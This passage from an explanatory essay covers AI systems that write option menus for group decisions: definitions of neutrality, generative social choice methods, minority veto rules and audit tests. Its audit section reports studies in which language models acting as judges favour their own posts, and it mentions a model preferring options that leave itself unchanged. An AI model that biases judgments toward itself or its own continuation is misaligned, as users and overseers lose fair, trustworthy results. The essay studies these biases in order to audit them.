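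To work out what would have happened, though, one has to specify the system's default behavior. In the simulations, the default was to walk to the mother, so the right career was by definition whatever she said. If the default had been to walk to the father, his answer would have counted instead. Whoever sets the default, rather than the system, therefore decides whose answer counts. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so people who want to correct an AI proposer as they go may have to give up strict independence.

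Independence from a proposer's habits is harder to define than independence from its stake in the outcome. A language model with no stake may still write some options more often than others. Checking whether a different model would have written the same menu doesn't rule out this skew, because models can share habits. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, for example, menus from 21 models were barely more varied than menus from one.

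### Being even-handed between viewpoints

People who ask for a politically neutral menu usually mean something more modest, namely that it should treat the main points of view fairly. Political philosophers distinguish several things this could mean. They mostly have the state in mind, but the distinctions also apply to a proposer:

- Neutrality of aim: the proposer doesn't intend to help any viewpoint. John Rawls thought that the state should be neutral in this sense.
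- Neutrality of procedure: the proposer follows rules that one can justify without assuming that any viewpoint is better than another. This is close to what Will Kymlicka called "justificatory neutrality" in 1989, when he argued that it was the kind liberals should care about.
- Neutrality of effect: the menu helps or hinders every viewpoint to the same degree. Joseph Raz's account in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) is close to this.

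Suppose a developer tells a model to list the five most widely discussed policies on illegal drugs. The developer may have no preference among the policies, and the same rule applies to all of them, but the list still favors those that are already well known. Phillips-Brown argues that such effects sometimes justify a complaint. If a search engine gives a lot of weight to how well known a topic is, it will rank a little-known party near the bottom. The party can fairly object, because the engine could just as well have given fame less weight. But a party whose pages are less relevant under every possible weighting has no such complaint.

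Defining equal effects also requires a baseline, which could be an equal number of options for each viewpoint or a number in proportion to its support. Justified representation is closer to the proportional baseline. It requires that every large enough group with shared preferences get an option it supports.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no AI system can be fully neutral. A moderate position is still a position, and staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can be certain of a decision-maker's intentions or of all the consequences of a decision, so neutrality is also hard to verify. But they take from Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to approximate it:

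| Applies to | Technique | What it involves | A drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | Declining to answer | Withholds useful information |
| One answer | Avoidance | Giving related facts instead of an answer | Facts can hint at a view |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable viewpoints | Somebody decides what is reasonable |
| One answer | Output transparency | Labelling a biased answer as biased | The answer may still influence people |
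| One system | Uniform neutrality | Giving similar answers whoever asks | Ignores individual needs |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | Matching each user's own views | May reinforce those views |
| One system | System transparency | Publishing the system's known leanings | The leanings remain |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Having many systems with different leanings | Most systems now lean the same way |

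Some of these don't apply to a menu for a group. A chatbot can match each user's views separately, but a group that shares one menu has no single view to match. If a proposer refuses to offer anything, the group is left with the default, which favours whoever likes it.

Reasonable pluralism comes closest to what people want from a menu. Fisher and colleagues take the term from Rawls, and note that he deliberately left "reasonable" vague. Someone therefore has to decide which views to leave out, because a menu of every view that anyone holds would be too long to read and might give a conspiracy theory the same standing as a well-supported claim.

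Fisher and colleagues also tested several language models on 3,000 prompts that asked for political opinions. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in 20.8% of its answers, and Llama 3.3 did so in 8.1%. These models are now old, and GPT-4o labelled the answers. Its labels matched two human checkers' judgments only 75% of the time across the study's tasks. The labels also record what type of answer a model gave, but not which viewpoints it left out.

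### When the proposer is still being trained

All five definitions compare the menu with a standard, such as the full range of options or a fair list of viewpoints. If the model's own training produced that standard, the definition is circular.

A developer might, for example, call training neutral if two answers with equal scores keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. With the usual penalty for departing from the reference model, ideal training always passes this test, whichever answer the reference model favoured, so the test can't reveal whether the reference model was skewed.

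Repeated training makes this worse. Suppose the developer allows the odds between two viewpoints to change by at most 25% per round, and uses each round's trained model as the reference for the next. If the odds rise by 20% each time, every round stays within the limit. But after ten rounds the odds have risen by a factor of 1.2^10, or about 6.2, so two viewpoints that started equally common now appear 86% and 14% of the time.

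| Definition | Circular if | Survives if |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | the model's probabilities determine which texts count as possible | all texts count, including gibberish |
| Even coverage | the range consists of what the model already writes | people choose the range and the measure of distance beforehand |
| Same outcome | the other possible menus are samples from the model | people outside the training process supply the other menus |
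| Independence | an earlier version of the model serves as the unbiased proposer | people fix a default that doesn't come from the model |
| Even-handedness | a model lists the viewpoints or judges which are reasonable | the list comes from the people concerned |

The same-outcome definition can reward a loss of variety. If the other possible menus are sampled from the model, a model that writes the same menu every time satisfies the definition, because it never offers a different menu that could change the result.

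Circularity is easier to avoid with even coverage, but measuring distance with an embedding model can bring some of it back. Embedding models also learn from large collections of text, and may place an unusual view very close to a common one. The menu could then appear to cover a view that it leaves out.

The ban on favouring oneself still works, with little change, when there is no fixed set of options. It requires only that the proposer treat options that benefit its developer the same way as similar options that benefit someone else, so applying it doesn't require a model of unbiased behaviour. But it covers only part of the problem, because an AI model can leave out most traditional answers without anyone gaining from it.

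### Should we give up on neutrality?

A sceptic would say that these definitions either rule out every useful menu or leave the important decision to whoever sets the standard. Once somebody chooses miles per hour over minutes per mile, the town knows which menu is even, but it should have debated that choice of unit. Calling the menu neutral may prevent that debate. Phillips-Brown says that technology companies have long used claims of neutrality to deflect criticism, and he calls neutrality a red herring. He thinks we should ask which values influence the results, and whether they should.

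The sceptic can also point to cases where neutrality would be wrong. Phillips-Brown gives the example of a search engine that rightly overrides relevance by refusing to show child pornography even to people who are looking for it. A proposer that won't offer a town the option of driving out a minority isn't neutral either, and few people would want it to be. Grimmelmann thinks the search neutrality debate also drew attention away from real problems, such as antitrust violations and hidden advertising, that better-established laws already covered.

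A relativist accepts that there is no neutrality in general, but thinks that neutrality relative to a stated standard is still worth having. Phillips-Brown himself says that a search engine can be "locally" neutral, meaning that it excludes values of one kind, such as political ones. The renaming test for voting rules is also relative to a fixed list of options, and nobody calls May's theorem empty for that reason.

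The relativist can add that reasonable standards often agree. A menu with speed limits of 30, 31 and 32 mph is badly lopsided whether we measure miles per hour, minutes per mile or the car's energy, so its proposer can't defend it by saying that evenness is relative. Many complaints about menus may be like this. If so, people can show that a menu is skewed without first agreeing on the correct measure.

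The sceptic's best answer is that the proposer may get to choose the standard. There are countless ways to describe a text, and a proposer who keeps looking will probably find one that makes almost any menu look balanced. The relativist must therefore require someone else to set the standard before the proposer writes anything. Whoever sets it gains some power, but their choice is at least public, whereas there is no record of the options a proposer leaves off the menu.

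The remaining disagreement is partly about whether people can agree on a standard without first settling their other differences. The sceptic expects people to carry their disagreement about values into the choice of standard. The relativist can reply that two parties who disagree about nearly every policy may still agree that each should write half the options. That would be neutral between the two of them, but a third party that nobody consulted would have good reason to object.

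## What can be guaranteed in place of neutrality?

Neutrality protects options, so it is hard to define when nobody has written them all down. A guarantee could instead protect people, by ensuring that every large enough group supports something on the AI system's list. Researchers have proved such guarantees, but the proofs assume that the AI system can write what each group wants, so groups also need rules that limit the system's role as proposer.

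### Justified representation

Suppose 100 people are choosing five statements for a report, and each person can approve as many as they like:

| People | Statements they approve |
|---|---|
| 60 | A1, A2, A3, A4, A5 |
| 20 | B |
| 20 | C |

If the five most approved statements win, the group of 60 fills every place and the other 40 people get nothing. Justified representation rules this out. There are 20 people for each place, so any 20 who agree on a statement have a claim to a place. More exactly, with n people and k places, every group of at least n/k people who all approve the same statement must include someone who approves a statement on the final list. In this example, B and C must both be on the list.

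Justified representation is a fairly weak condition. Suppose 80 people hold one view and 20 hold the opposite view. A list with one statement for the 80 and four for the 20 meets the condition, because everyone approves of at least one statement, but it makes the minority look like the majority. The condition also covers only the statements on the ballot. If the proposer had left B off, its 20 supporters would have had no statement to agree on, and so no claim to a place on the list.

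### Covering every possible statement

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) extends the guarantee to every statement that anyone could write on the topic. It gives the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, in which voters could choose only between the status quo and a clean break with the EU, though more might have supported something in between.

Nobody can list every possible statement, so the method relies on two kinds of request to a language model:

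- A generative query gives the model a set of people and a number r. It asks for the statement whose r-th highest rating among those people is as high as possible. If r is 20, this is the statement that does best at getting high ratings from 20 people at once.
- A discriminative query asks the model to predict how one person would rate one statement.

With 100 people and five places, the algorithm works like this:

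1. Use a generative query to find the best statement for some 20 of the 100 people.
2. Use discriminative queries to predict everyone's rating of it, and match the 20 people with the highest ratings to that statement.
3. Set those 20 people aside, and repeat with the remaining 80, then 60, and so on.

If the model answers every query perfectly, the list satisfies what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. Each statement represents 20 people, and for any rating t, no group of 20 or more people would all rate some other statement t or higher while each rating the statement that represents them below t.

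To see why, suppose there were such a group, and consider the first time the algorithm matches one of its members to a statement. The whole group is still available, so the model could return the statement that they would all rate at least t. The statement it does return must therefore be one that at least 20 people rate at least t. The algorithm matches the 20 people who rate it highest, so that member rates their own statement at least t, which is a contradiction.

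With 80 people on one side and 20 on the other, the balanced condition rules out the misleading list because four minority statements would have to represent 80 people, at least 60 of whom disagree with them. But the guarantee still requires only one member of each group to do well. Fish and colleagues show that a stronger version is sometimes impossible to satisfy. It would require that no large group could find a statement that all its members prefer to the ones representing them.

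The model also has to read enough opinions at once. With 100 people and five places, no algorithm can guarantee even ordinary justified representation if each generative query covers only 16 people, however many queries it makes. The model might keep returning statements that appeal only to the 16 people in each query. For a large population, a random sample is enough if people's preferences have some structure, and the required sample size doesn't depend on the population's size.

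### The abortion pilot

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tested the method on public opinion about abortion, using GPT-4o for both kinds of query. They asked 100 US residents to describe their views and rate some example statements. GPT-4o's predictions of these ratings were off by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. GPT-4o was bad at identifying groups of like-minded people, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm for that and had GPT-4o write a statement for each group.

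Three of the five final statements clearly supported abortion rights and one clearly opposed them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. The researchers then asked 100 new people to rate these statements, along with five that GPT-4o had written after simply reading all the original responses. They matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating.

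| | Fish and colleagues' method | GPT-4o asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People represented "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| People represented less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group with a shared complaint | 5 | 9 |

The last row counts people who would all give some statement from the other list a rating that none of them gave their own statement. Violating the guarantee takes 20 such people, so neither list failed this test. But GPT-4o wrote all ten statements, so the test couldn't detect a group whose preferred statement the model never writes. The small gap between the two lists suggests that most of the benefit came from GPT-4o rather than the algorithm, at least on a familiar topic like abortion.

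### When the model misses the best statement

The proof assumes that the generative query finds the best of all possible statements. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* argues that relying on this query gives the language model a new form of agenda control, because nobody can see how the model interprets the request or which parts of people's opinions it emphasises.

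Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, work out how much of the guarantee survives when the model makes mistakes. They also replace the fixed number of places with a word limit, so a group of 20% of the people has a claim to 20% of the words. Their result uses four measures of error:

| Measure | Meaning | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| β | Predicted ratings are off by at most β | A group's ratings can fall short by 2β |
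| δ | The statement found may have its support at a rating up to δ lower than requested | They can fall short by a further δ |
| γ | The statement has at least a share γ of the best statement's supporters | A group must be 1/γ times as large to have a claim |
| μ | The model may miss statements longer than a share μ of the allowed length | It must be a further 1/μ times as large |

For example, suppose people rate statements from 1 to 6, β and δ are both 1, γ is 0.8 and μ is 0.9. A group that needed 20 people to claim a statement now needs 20/(0.8 × 0.9), which rounds up to 28. Even a group of 28 might all be matched to statements they rate only 3, although somebody could have written one they would all rate 6.

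No algorithm can do better on the ratings with queries this inaccurate. Boehmer and colleagues' lower bound for group size approaches their guarantee as the number of statements grows.

The model's blind spots mainly affect γ and δ, which must hold for every possible set of people. Suppose 20 people want a statement based on their religious beliefs, and the model offers them only secular ones that none of them supports at any useful level. Then γ is zero for that group, and the bound guarantees nothing. The algorithm doesn't need the size of the errors as an input, so it can run normally without anyone noticing this problem.

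Boehmer and colleagues built a working version called PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), which uses GPT-4o and needs only some text from each person and a word limit. They tested it on three sets of 80 drug reviews, with a limit of 160 words, and on 41 people's suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, with a limit of 164 words. The table compares PROSE with giving GPT-4o all the comments and asking it for a proportional list.

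| Dataset | Average rating, PROSE | Average rating, single request | Violations, PROSE | Violations, single request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all ratings equally common | 3.42 | 2.76 | 19% | 65% |
| Birth control, only extreme and middling ratings | 3.87 | 3.10 | 14% | 36% |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 | 2.75 | 10% | 39% |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 3.06 | 5% | 13% |

The violation columns show how many of 100 alternative statements would have given some large enough group a valid complaint. PROSE did much better than the single request, but it did not satisfy the exact guarantee on any dataset.

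GPT-4o also supplied the ratings, because the researchers couldn't ask the people who wrote the comments. They used a different and more expensive prompt so that PROSE wouldn't be rating its own output. The two sets of predicted ratings had a fairly low correlation, so at least one must often be wrong. The 100 alternative statements came from PROSE's own drafts, so this test, like the abortion pilot, could not find statements that the model is unable to write.

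### A minority's right to block

A group that needs a single statement can't give each minority its own, but it can let minorities block statements. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) adapts the proportional veto core, a condition that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. Under this condition, for example, a statement can't win if 30% of people all prefer the same 70% of the alternatives to it.

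With AI-written statements, "70% of the alternatives" means statements that together make up 70% of what the model would write. A coalition T, out of n people, can block a statement if its members all prefer some set of alternatives to it and

(probability that the model writes something from the set) > 1 − |T|/n + ε,

where ε is a margin for error. Some statement always survives if ε is above zero.

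Suppose a model writes interchangeable neutral summaries 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time, and a slight majority prefers the insult. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine used, picks the insult because it treats the neutral summaries as clones of a single losing option. Under the veto rule, even 2% of people can block the insult, because they prefer the other 99% of what the model writes. But if the model wrote insults half the time, it would take more than half of the people to block one. A minority's veto therefore gets weaker as the model produces more of what the minority objects to.

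The rule proposed by Chooi and colleagues deliberately departs from neutrality. They point out that a neutral rule in effect gives every option equal weight, while theirs gives more weight to statements that the model writes more often. They say the rule is fair only if people broadly accept the source of the statements.

To find a statement that survives, their algorithm draws many drafts from the model. It then repeatedly picks a person at random and removes their least favourite remaining draft, until one is left. The number of drafts needed doesn't depend on population size. For 95% confidence with ε = 0.1, the formula in their proof gives about 10,800 drafts, far more than anyone could read. In their experiments, 20 drafts and 20 voters were usually enough, but those voters were simulated.

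The same experiments show how a model's blind spots can affect a particular population. Chooi and colleagues had GPT models write common-ground statements, first for a mixed population of simulated Americans and then for conservatives only. They scored each statement by the smallest ε at which nobody could block it, so a score of 0 is best. These are the average scores for statements about abortion:

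| How the statement was chosen | Mixed population | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule, using drafts written from voters' points of view | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Model told only the topic | 0.010 | 0.278 |
| Model shown 20 drafts | 0.006 | 0.231 |
| Model shown the drafts and how voters ranked them | 0.003 | 0.198 |
| Model shown descriptions of the voters | 0.003 | 0.107 |
| Random draft | 0.061 | 0.175 |

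For conservatives, a random draft did better than three of the model's four versions. Abortion was the most extreme case. On healthcare, the model that knew only the topic scored slightly better with conservatives than with the mixed population. The veto rule did well throughout, partly because its drafts came from the voters' simulated points of view instead of from a general request for common ground.

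### Building fairness into each word

The methods above treat the language model as a black box and choose among the texts it produces. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* instead builds a statement one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a reference model suggests a few likely next tokens, which creates a tree of possible statements. A separate model for each person, prompted with that person's opinion, assigns a probability to every statement in the tree. The method treats this probability as a measure of how much the person likes the statement.

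It then chooses a lottery over the statements that maximises the product of everyone's expected values. Suppose six people like only statement X, four like only statement Y, and each values their favourite at 1. If the lottery picks X with probability p, the product is p⁶(1 − p)⁴, which is highest at p = 0.6. This lottery is in the "ex-ante core", so no group could use its share of the probability to make some members better off without making other members worse off. The four people who like Y control 40% of the probability, and the lottery already gives them Y 40% of the time.

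The guarantee covers only the statements in the tree. Because the number of statements grows very quickly with their length, the researchers shorten the process by choosing several tokens at once, which removes many possible statements. They prove that removing the statements everyone values most can make the result worse by any factor, however large. The reference model can do similar damage by never suggesting a token in some people's preferred statement.

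A group that wants one statement instead of a lottery also gets no guarantee. For such a group, the researchers search the tree for the statement that is best for the least satisfied person. On their automated measure, where lower is better, their best search method scored 2.87 on average, compared with 6.35 for choosing the best of four ordinary drafts and 15.69 for the original Habermas Machine. They tested only three questions, and their method searched for statements that score well on the same measure used to judge it. The original machine also used a different language model, which may explain some of its poor score.

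### Rival proposers

All these guarantees are limited by what the proposer can write, so it may help to have more than one proposer. When the options lie on a single scale, competition for votes pushes two proposers towards what the median voter wants. Each also has a reason to offer any popular option that the other leaves out. Competition is less reliable when majority preferences form a cycle, because whoever makes the last offer then has an advantage.

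Generative social choice can easily include statements from rival sources. Boehmer and colleagues note that their guarantee holds even if other sources add statements to the pool at each step, because the algorithm still picks the statement with the most support.

But models trained alike may not provide real competition. In the earlier example, a model with a 5% chance of writing a certain compromise in each draft left it out of 44% of its 16-draft menus. If a second model with the same habits writes another 16 drafts, the chance that both menus lack the compromise is 19%. If the second model instead has a 20% chance of writing it in each draft, that falls to about 1%. The available evidence suggests the first case is more realistic, since menus drawn from 21 models were barely more varied than menus from one.

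Simulated people could also act as rivals. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that answers a controversial question by asking AI simulations of individuals. Asking all of them would take too long, so the system might pick 10 out of 1,000. If 200 people all value some unselected answer at t or more, the paper's ideal guarantee requires at least two of the selected answers to each be worth t or more to someone in that group. In practice the guarantee is approximate and weakens as the simulations become less faithful to the people they represent. The experiments checked only whether the selected answers represented the other simulations. If one model runs all the simulations, its blind spots could affect every rival.

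*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) compares AI-written "bridging" statements with six parties' own press releases on 12 legislative projects, counting how many clusters of simulated lawmakers each text covers. The comparison is useful because the press releases come from outside the model. However, a party usually writes a press release to promote its own position, so a bridging statement could cover more clusters than the press releases without being better than what the parties would write if they were seeking common ground.

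### Options written by participants

If anyone can add an option, the proposer can no longer keep a popular one off the menu. Agenda theory predicts that this will have a large effect when there is a Condorcet winner and the voting rule always elects it, because if the proposer leaves that option out, any participant who thinks of it can add it, and it will win.

Fish and colleagues suggest checking the AI's list against participants' own statements. People would vote on each other's statements as well as on the AI's list, and the group would adopt the list only if none of the participants' statements revealed a violation of balanced justified representation. If one did, the group could run the process again or choose a fair list from the statements people had voted on. This would make the process at least as good as one without AI, even if the model's output were completely corrupted.

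A single participant's statement left off the AI's list can show that the list is unfair if it has enough support, even if people usually prefer AI-written statements. In Fish and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o predicted that people would prefer an AI-written statement to a random participant's about 75% of the time.

The group can also select only from what people wrote. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* applies balanced justified representation to this kind of selection and adds a diversity condition. A selection fails this condition if swapping a chosen opinion for an unchosen one that is unlike all the others would keep the representation guarantee intact.

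Participants may also overlook an option that most of them would like. Some may try to manipulate the vote by adding a spoiler or near-copies of existing options, so an open menu needs a voting rule that near-copies can't easily distort. Somebody also has to remove spam and abuse, which gives them some control over the menu.

### Rejecting the whole menu

A "none of these" option limits the proposer only if people find the resulting default tolerable. The evidence for this, such as the effect of Oregon's safety net for school budgets, comes from cases in which humans made the proposals.

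If voters reject a menu and the same system keeps writing new ones until a deadline, they may accept something they dislike because they expect the final offer to be worse. A group could avoid this by fixing an acceptable default in advance and having a different proposer write the next menu.

When a group is deciding how an AI model should behave, the natural default is the model's current behaviour. Rejecting every proposal leaves that behaviour in place, so a right to reject is of little use to people who dislike how the model behaves now. They might do better with a cautious interim rule, such as having the model decline to take a side on the disputed question until the group agrees.

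People could also reject individual options. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) studies "collective consent", in which society first excludes options it considers indefensible and somebody else later chooses among the rest. Because any remaining option could be chosen, society must be able to justify allowing each one by itself. This protects people from the worst options but can't add a missing one. A group that can exclude options too easily could also misuse this process by removing the Condorcet winner before the vote.

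### Keeping the generator separate

When people are deciding how a model should behave, a different model could write their options. Agenda theory supports this because a sole proposer does little harm if its preferences are roughly those of the median voter. Using a different model removes the proposer's direct stake in the result, such as a preference for options that would leave it unchanged. It also prevents the current habits of the model under discussion from determining both the menu and the default.

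Chooi and colleagues suggest two possible sources of statements. One is a base model, which hasn't yet had the extra training that turns it into a chatbot. They cite research by David Rozado in which base models appeared more politically moderate than models with that training. The other is a model trained specifically to provide a fair starting point. They offer no test of whether people would accept the resulting menu from either source.

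Using a separate model to choose the options doesn't remove habits that models share. Asking one model for variety worked better than adding other models, so the instructions may matter more than which model receives them. An organisation that writes the instructions may have a stake in the result, and it has considerable power over the options even if it uses a separate model.

### Legal duties on ranking systems

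Existing law deals with a narrower problem. Article 6(5) of the EU's Digital Markets Act (2022) forbids "gatekeepers", large platforms designated by the European Commission, to rank their own products and services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. It also covers related crawling and indexing, and requires transparent, fair and non-discriminatory ranking conditions. The Act's definition of ranking includes virtual assistants and applies even when the user sees only one result. The ban could therefore reach an AI assistant that steers people to its owner's shop, if the assistant is part of a service that the Commission has designated. But the ban compares a gatekeeper's products and services with those of third parties. A draft policy or an answer to a moral question is usually neither a product nor a service, and an option that nobody has written has no owner who could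 complain about its omission.

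## How can an AI proposer be audited?

Rules for AI proposers are useful only if someone can check whether a system follows them. The table lists four main tests an auditor can use, starting with the easiest.

| Test | Data it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the options' names and order | One menu, and access to rerun the system on it | Anything missing from that menu |
| Redraw the menu | Many menus from the same system, and people's preferences among all the options | Options the system never writes |
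| Check whether groups are represented | The menu, and something each participant wrote or rated | Options that no participant suggested |
| Compare the result with outside options | Options from other sources, and people's preferences between them and the result | Options that nobody supplied |

### Swapping names and order

An auditor can test neutrality in the literal sense by swapping the labels or positions of the options on a menu and running the system again. A proposal that wins under one label should still win under another.

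AI judges can fail this test badly. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a blog post for each of ten titles. Each model then picked the best post for each title, in some rounds with the correct model names on the posts and in others with the names rotated. Gemini chose its own posts 11% of the time under its own name and 51% of the time under Claude's. Claude chose its own posts 60% of the time under its own name and 18% under Gemini's. A neutral judge would have picked the same posts whatever the names, though the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain with only 30 posts.

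The obvious remedy is to hide the authors' names from the judges. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) does this by removing identifying details, giving each answer an anonymous label and shuffling the order separately for each judge. The judges can't access the key that links labels to authors.

Hiding names doesn't remove all favouritism. When Saraf and colleagues removed the labels, each model still picked its own posts 45% to 50% of the time. If the three models had agreed on which posts were best, these shares would have added up to 100%, but they added up to 142%. The models may recognise their own style or just like it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that telling models to be neutral did little to reduce the bias in tests where researchers also told them who they were, sometimes falsely.

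An auditor can test for order effects by trying all 24 orders of a four-option menu. A menu of 16 options has about 21 trillion orders, so the auditor would need a random sample. Rerunning an identical prompt changed the recommendation in 8% to 20% of Du's cases, so the auditor has to compare reordered runs with identical reruns to separate order effects from chance.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that AI summaries depend on the order in which a model receives people's comments. An auditor can check for this by shuffling the comments and seeing whether the system writes a different menu. This is closer to a test of anonymity than of neutrality, because it shows whether the system treats people alike.

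If a system fails a swap test, developers can often fix it by running both orders and averaging the results. Suppose a judge prefers a to b 80% of the time when a comes first and 50% of the time when b does. After averaging, a gets 65% whichever comes first. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) uses a similar method to make neural networks neutral when they act as voting rules. Some networks did worse on other fairness conditions when the researchers also averaged over a sample of voter orderings.

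A system can pass every swap test and still offer a terrible menu.

### Redrawing the menu

An auditor can measure the menu's influence by redrawing the menu many times and counting how often the winner changes. Political scientists did something similar with voting advice websites, which ask people whether they agree with a few dozen political statements and then name the party that best fits their answers. The sites' designers choose the statements, and different choices favour different parties.

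Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009), in *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection*, studied a voting advice site that the Flemish public broadcaster launched for Belgium's 2007 election. Its designers had chosen 36 statements from a shortlist of 50. A random sample of 1,000 people had answered all 50, so the researchers could work out what advice each person would have received from any other selection. They simulated 500,000 of the about 937 billion ways to choose 36 statements from 50.

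| Party or alliance | Average share of advice | Standard deviation (points) | Share of the 2007 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialists (SP.A-Spirit) | 39.2% | 7.2 | 16.3% |
| Christian democrats (CD&V-N-VA) | 16.0% | 4.1 | 29.6% |
| Far right (Vlaams Belang) | 12.5% | 3.6 | 19.0% |
| Liberals (VLD-Vivant) | 6.8% | 3.9 | 18.8% |
| Greens (Groen!) | 3.8% | 2.5 | 6.3% |

Depending on the selection, the site would have recommended the Christian democrats to between 5% and 32% of people, and the liberals to between 0.3% and 23%. These are the extremes of half a million draws. The results roughly followed a bell curve, so about 95% of selections would have given the Christian democrats between 8% and 24%. That is still a large range, given that any two selections share at least 22 statements, and about 26 on average. When the researchers gave more weight to the issues that each party emphasised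 in its manifesto, the average standard deviation rose from 4.3 to 5.5 points.

The selection the site used gave every party close to its average share, so it wasn't unusual for a selection from this shortlist. But the shortlist might have favoured some parties. The socialists received 39% of the advice and only 16% of the vote. This gap doesn't prove that the statements were skewed, because people also vote for reasons other than policy. More redraws couldn't settle the question, because every simulated selection came from the same 50 statements.

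Comparing separately designed menus avoids this problem. Walgrave and colleagues cite a study of two Dutch sites in 2006, which found that only 43% of the people who used both received the same advice. However, such sites can also differ in how they match people to parties.

Redrawing also doesn't show which menu is best. *A perfect match?* (2014) therefore uses a benchmark and checks how often the Belgian site matched voters with parties close to them on a left–right scale. The standard is clear, but it assumes that the scale is the right way to measure closeness.

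To apply the method to an AI proposer, an auditor would have the system rewrite the menu from the same inputs, perhaps 400 times. That many menus would give an estimate of the share that change the winner, accurate to within about five percentage points. Finding out what people think of all the new options is the expensive part. To do this, the auditor could pool the system's drafts, ask a sample of people to rate the whole pool, and simulate smaller menus by drawing from it. Someone also has to decide when two drafts count as the same option, since otherwise every paraphrase of the winning option would count as a new winner.

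A low rate of change isn't always good news. Suppose a certain compromise wins whenever it is on a menu of 16 independent drafts, and the same other option wins whenever it isn't:

| Chance that a draft contains the compromise | Menus that include it | Chance that two menus have different winners |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 5% |
| 5% | 56% | 49% |
| 1% | 15% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 3% |
| Never | 0% | 0% |

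The result is perfectly stable when the system never writes the most popular option. An auditor who looked only at stability would therefore give that system the best score, even though it makes the worst omission.

### Checking whether groups are represented

Participants' own words can reveal some of these omissions. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) develops an audit for deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss a topic in small groups and propose questions for a panel of experts. The panel has time for only a few questions, so a moderator usually picks which ones to ask.

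The audit is based on justified representation, which gives any n/k people with shared preferences a claim to a place when n people share k places. The researchers estimate how much a person values a question by how similar it is to the one that person proposed, using embeddings. A person's value for the whole list is their value for the best question on it. The audit then looks for the largest group with a shared complaint, meaning that some unchosen question is worth more to every member than the list is to any of them. The score is

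(size of the largest such group) × k/n.

A score of 1 or more means that a group large enough to deserve a place has a complaint. Lower scores are better.

For example, suppose 12 people share three places, so any four of them can claim one. Four people prefer an unchosen question about costs:

| Person | Value of the list | Value of the question about costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
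| 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

For each possible cut-off, the audit counts the people who value the list at or below the cut-off and the question above it. At 0.60 it counts persons 1, 2 and 3, and at 0.72 it counts persons 1, 2 and 4. No cut-off includes all four, because person 3 values the question at only 0.70, while person 4 values the list at 0.72. If nobody else prefers the question and no other question gets a higher count, the score is 3 × 3/12 = 0.75 and the list passes, even though four people prefer the question to the list.

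Only the n values that people place on the list can matter as cut-offs. Checking each one separately for all m proposed questions takes a number of steps proportional to mn². De and colleagues found a faster method that sorts people by their values and goes through each sorted order once, which reduces the number of steps to one proportional to mn log n. This is fast enough for a moderator to compare many lists during an event, and the researchers have added it to an online platform that organisers have used in more than 50 countries.

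The audit covered 12 past sessions on electoral reform and AI, with between 48 and 293 proposed questions each. The table averages the results across the sessions. For the random lists and the single attempts by GPT-4o, each session's score is itself an average over 100 lists.

| How the list was made | Average score | Sessions with a score of 1 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of participants' questions | 1.25 | 12 |
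| Moderator's choice | 1.10 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 0.82 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, best of 100 attempts | 0.44 | 0 |
| Best choice of participants' questions, found by an optimiser | 0.37 | 0 |

GPT-4o's lists scored better on average than the moderator's in ten of the 12 sessions, so letting an AI system write the menu would probably have improved representation in this setting. But the improvement didn't require AI-written questions. In the four largest sessions, an optimised selection of participants' own questions scored better than the best of GPT-4o's 100 attempts. The comparison is a little unfair to the moderators, since the optimiser and the best-of-100 method both used the audit's own score to pick a list.

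The scores use embeddings as a stand-in for people's opinions. De and colleagues checked that embeddings can usually distinguish duplicate questions from different ones, and that lists optimised with one embedding model also passed when scored with another. They couldn't ask the original participants for their opinions of the lists. The audit also covers only people who proposed a question.

The audit's most important limitation is that it compares the list only with questions that participants proposed. A list can get a perfect score even if it omits a question that everyone would have liked but nobody thought to ask. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests similarly using embeddings to measure how well the Habermas Machine's candidate statements cover a group's views, and calls for more research on such measures.

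### Comparing the result with outside options

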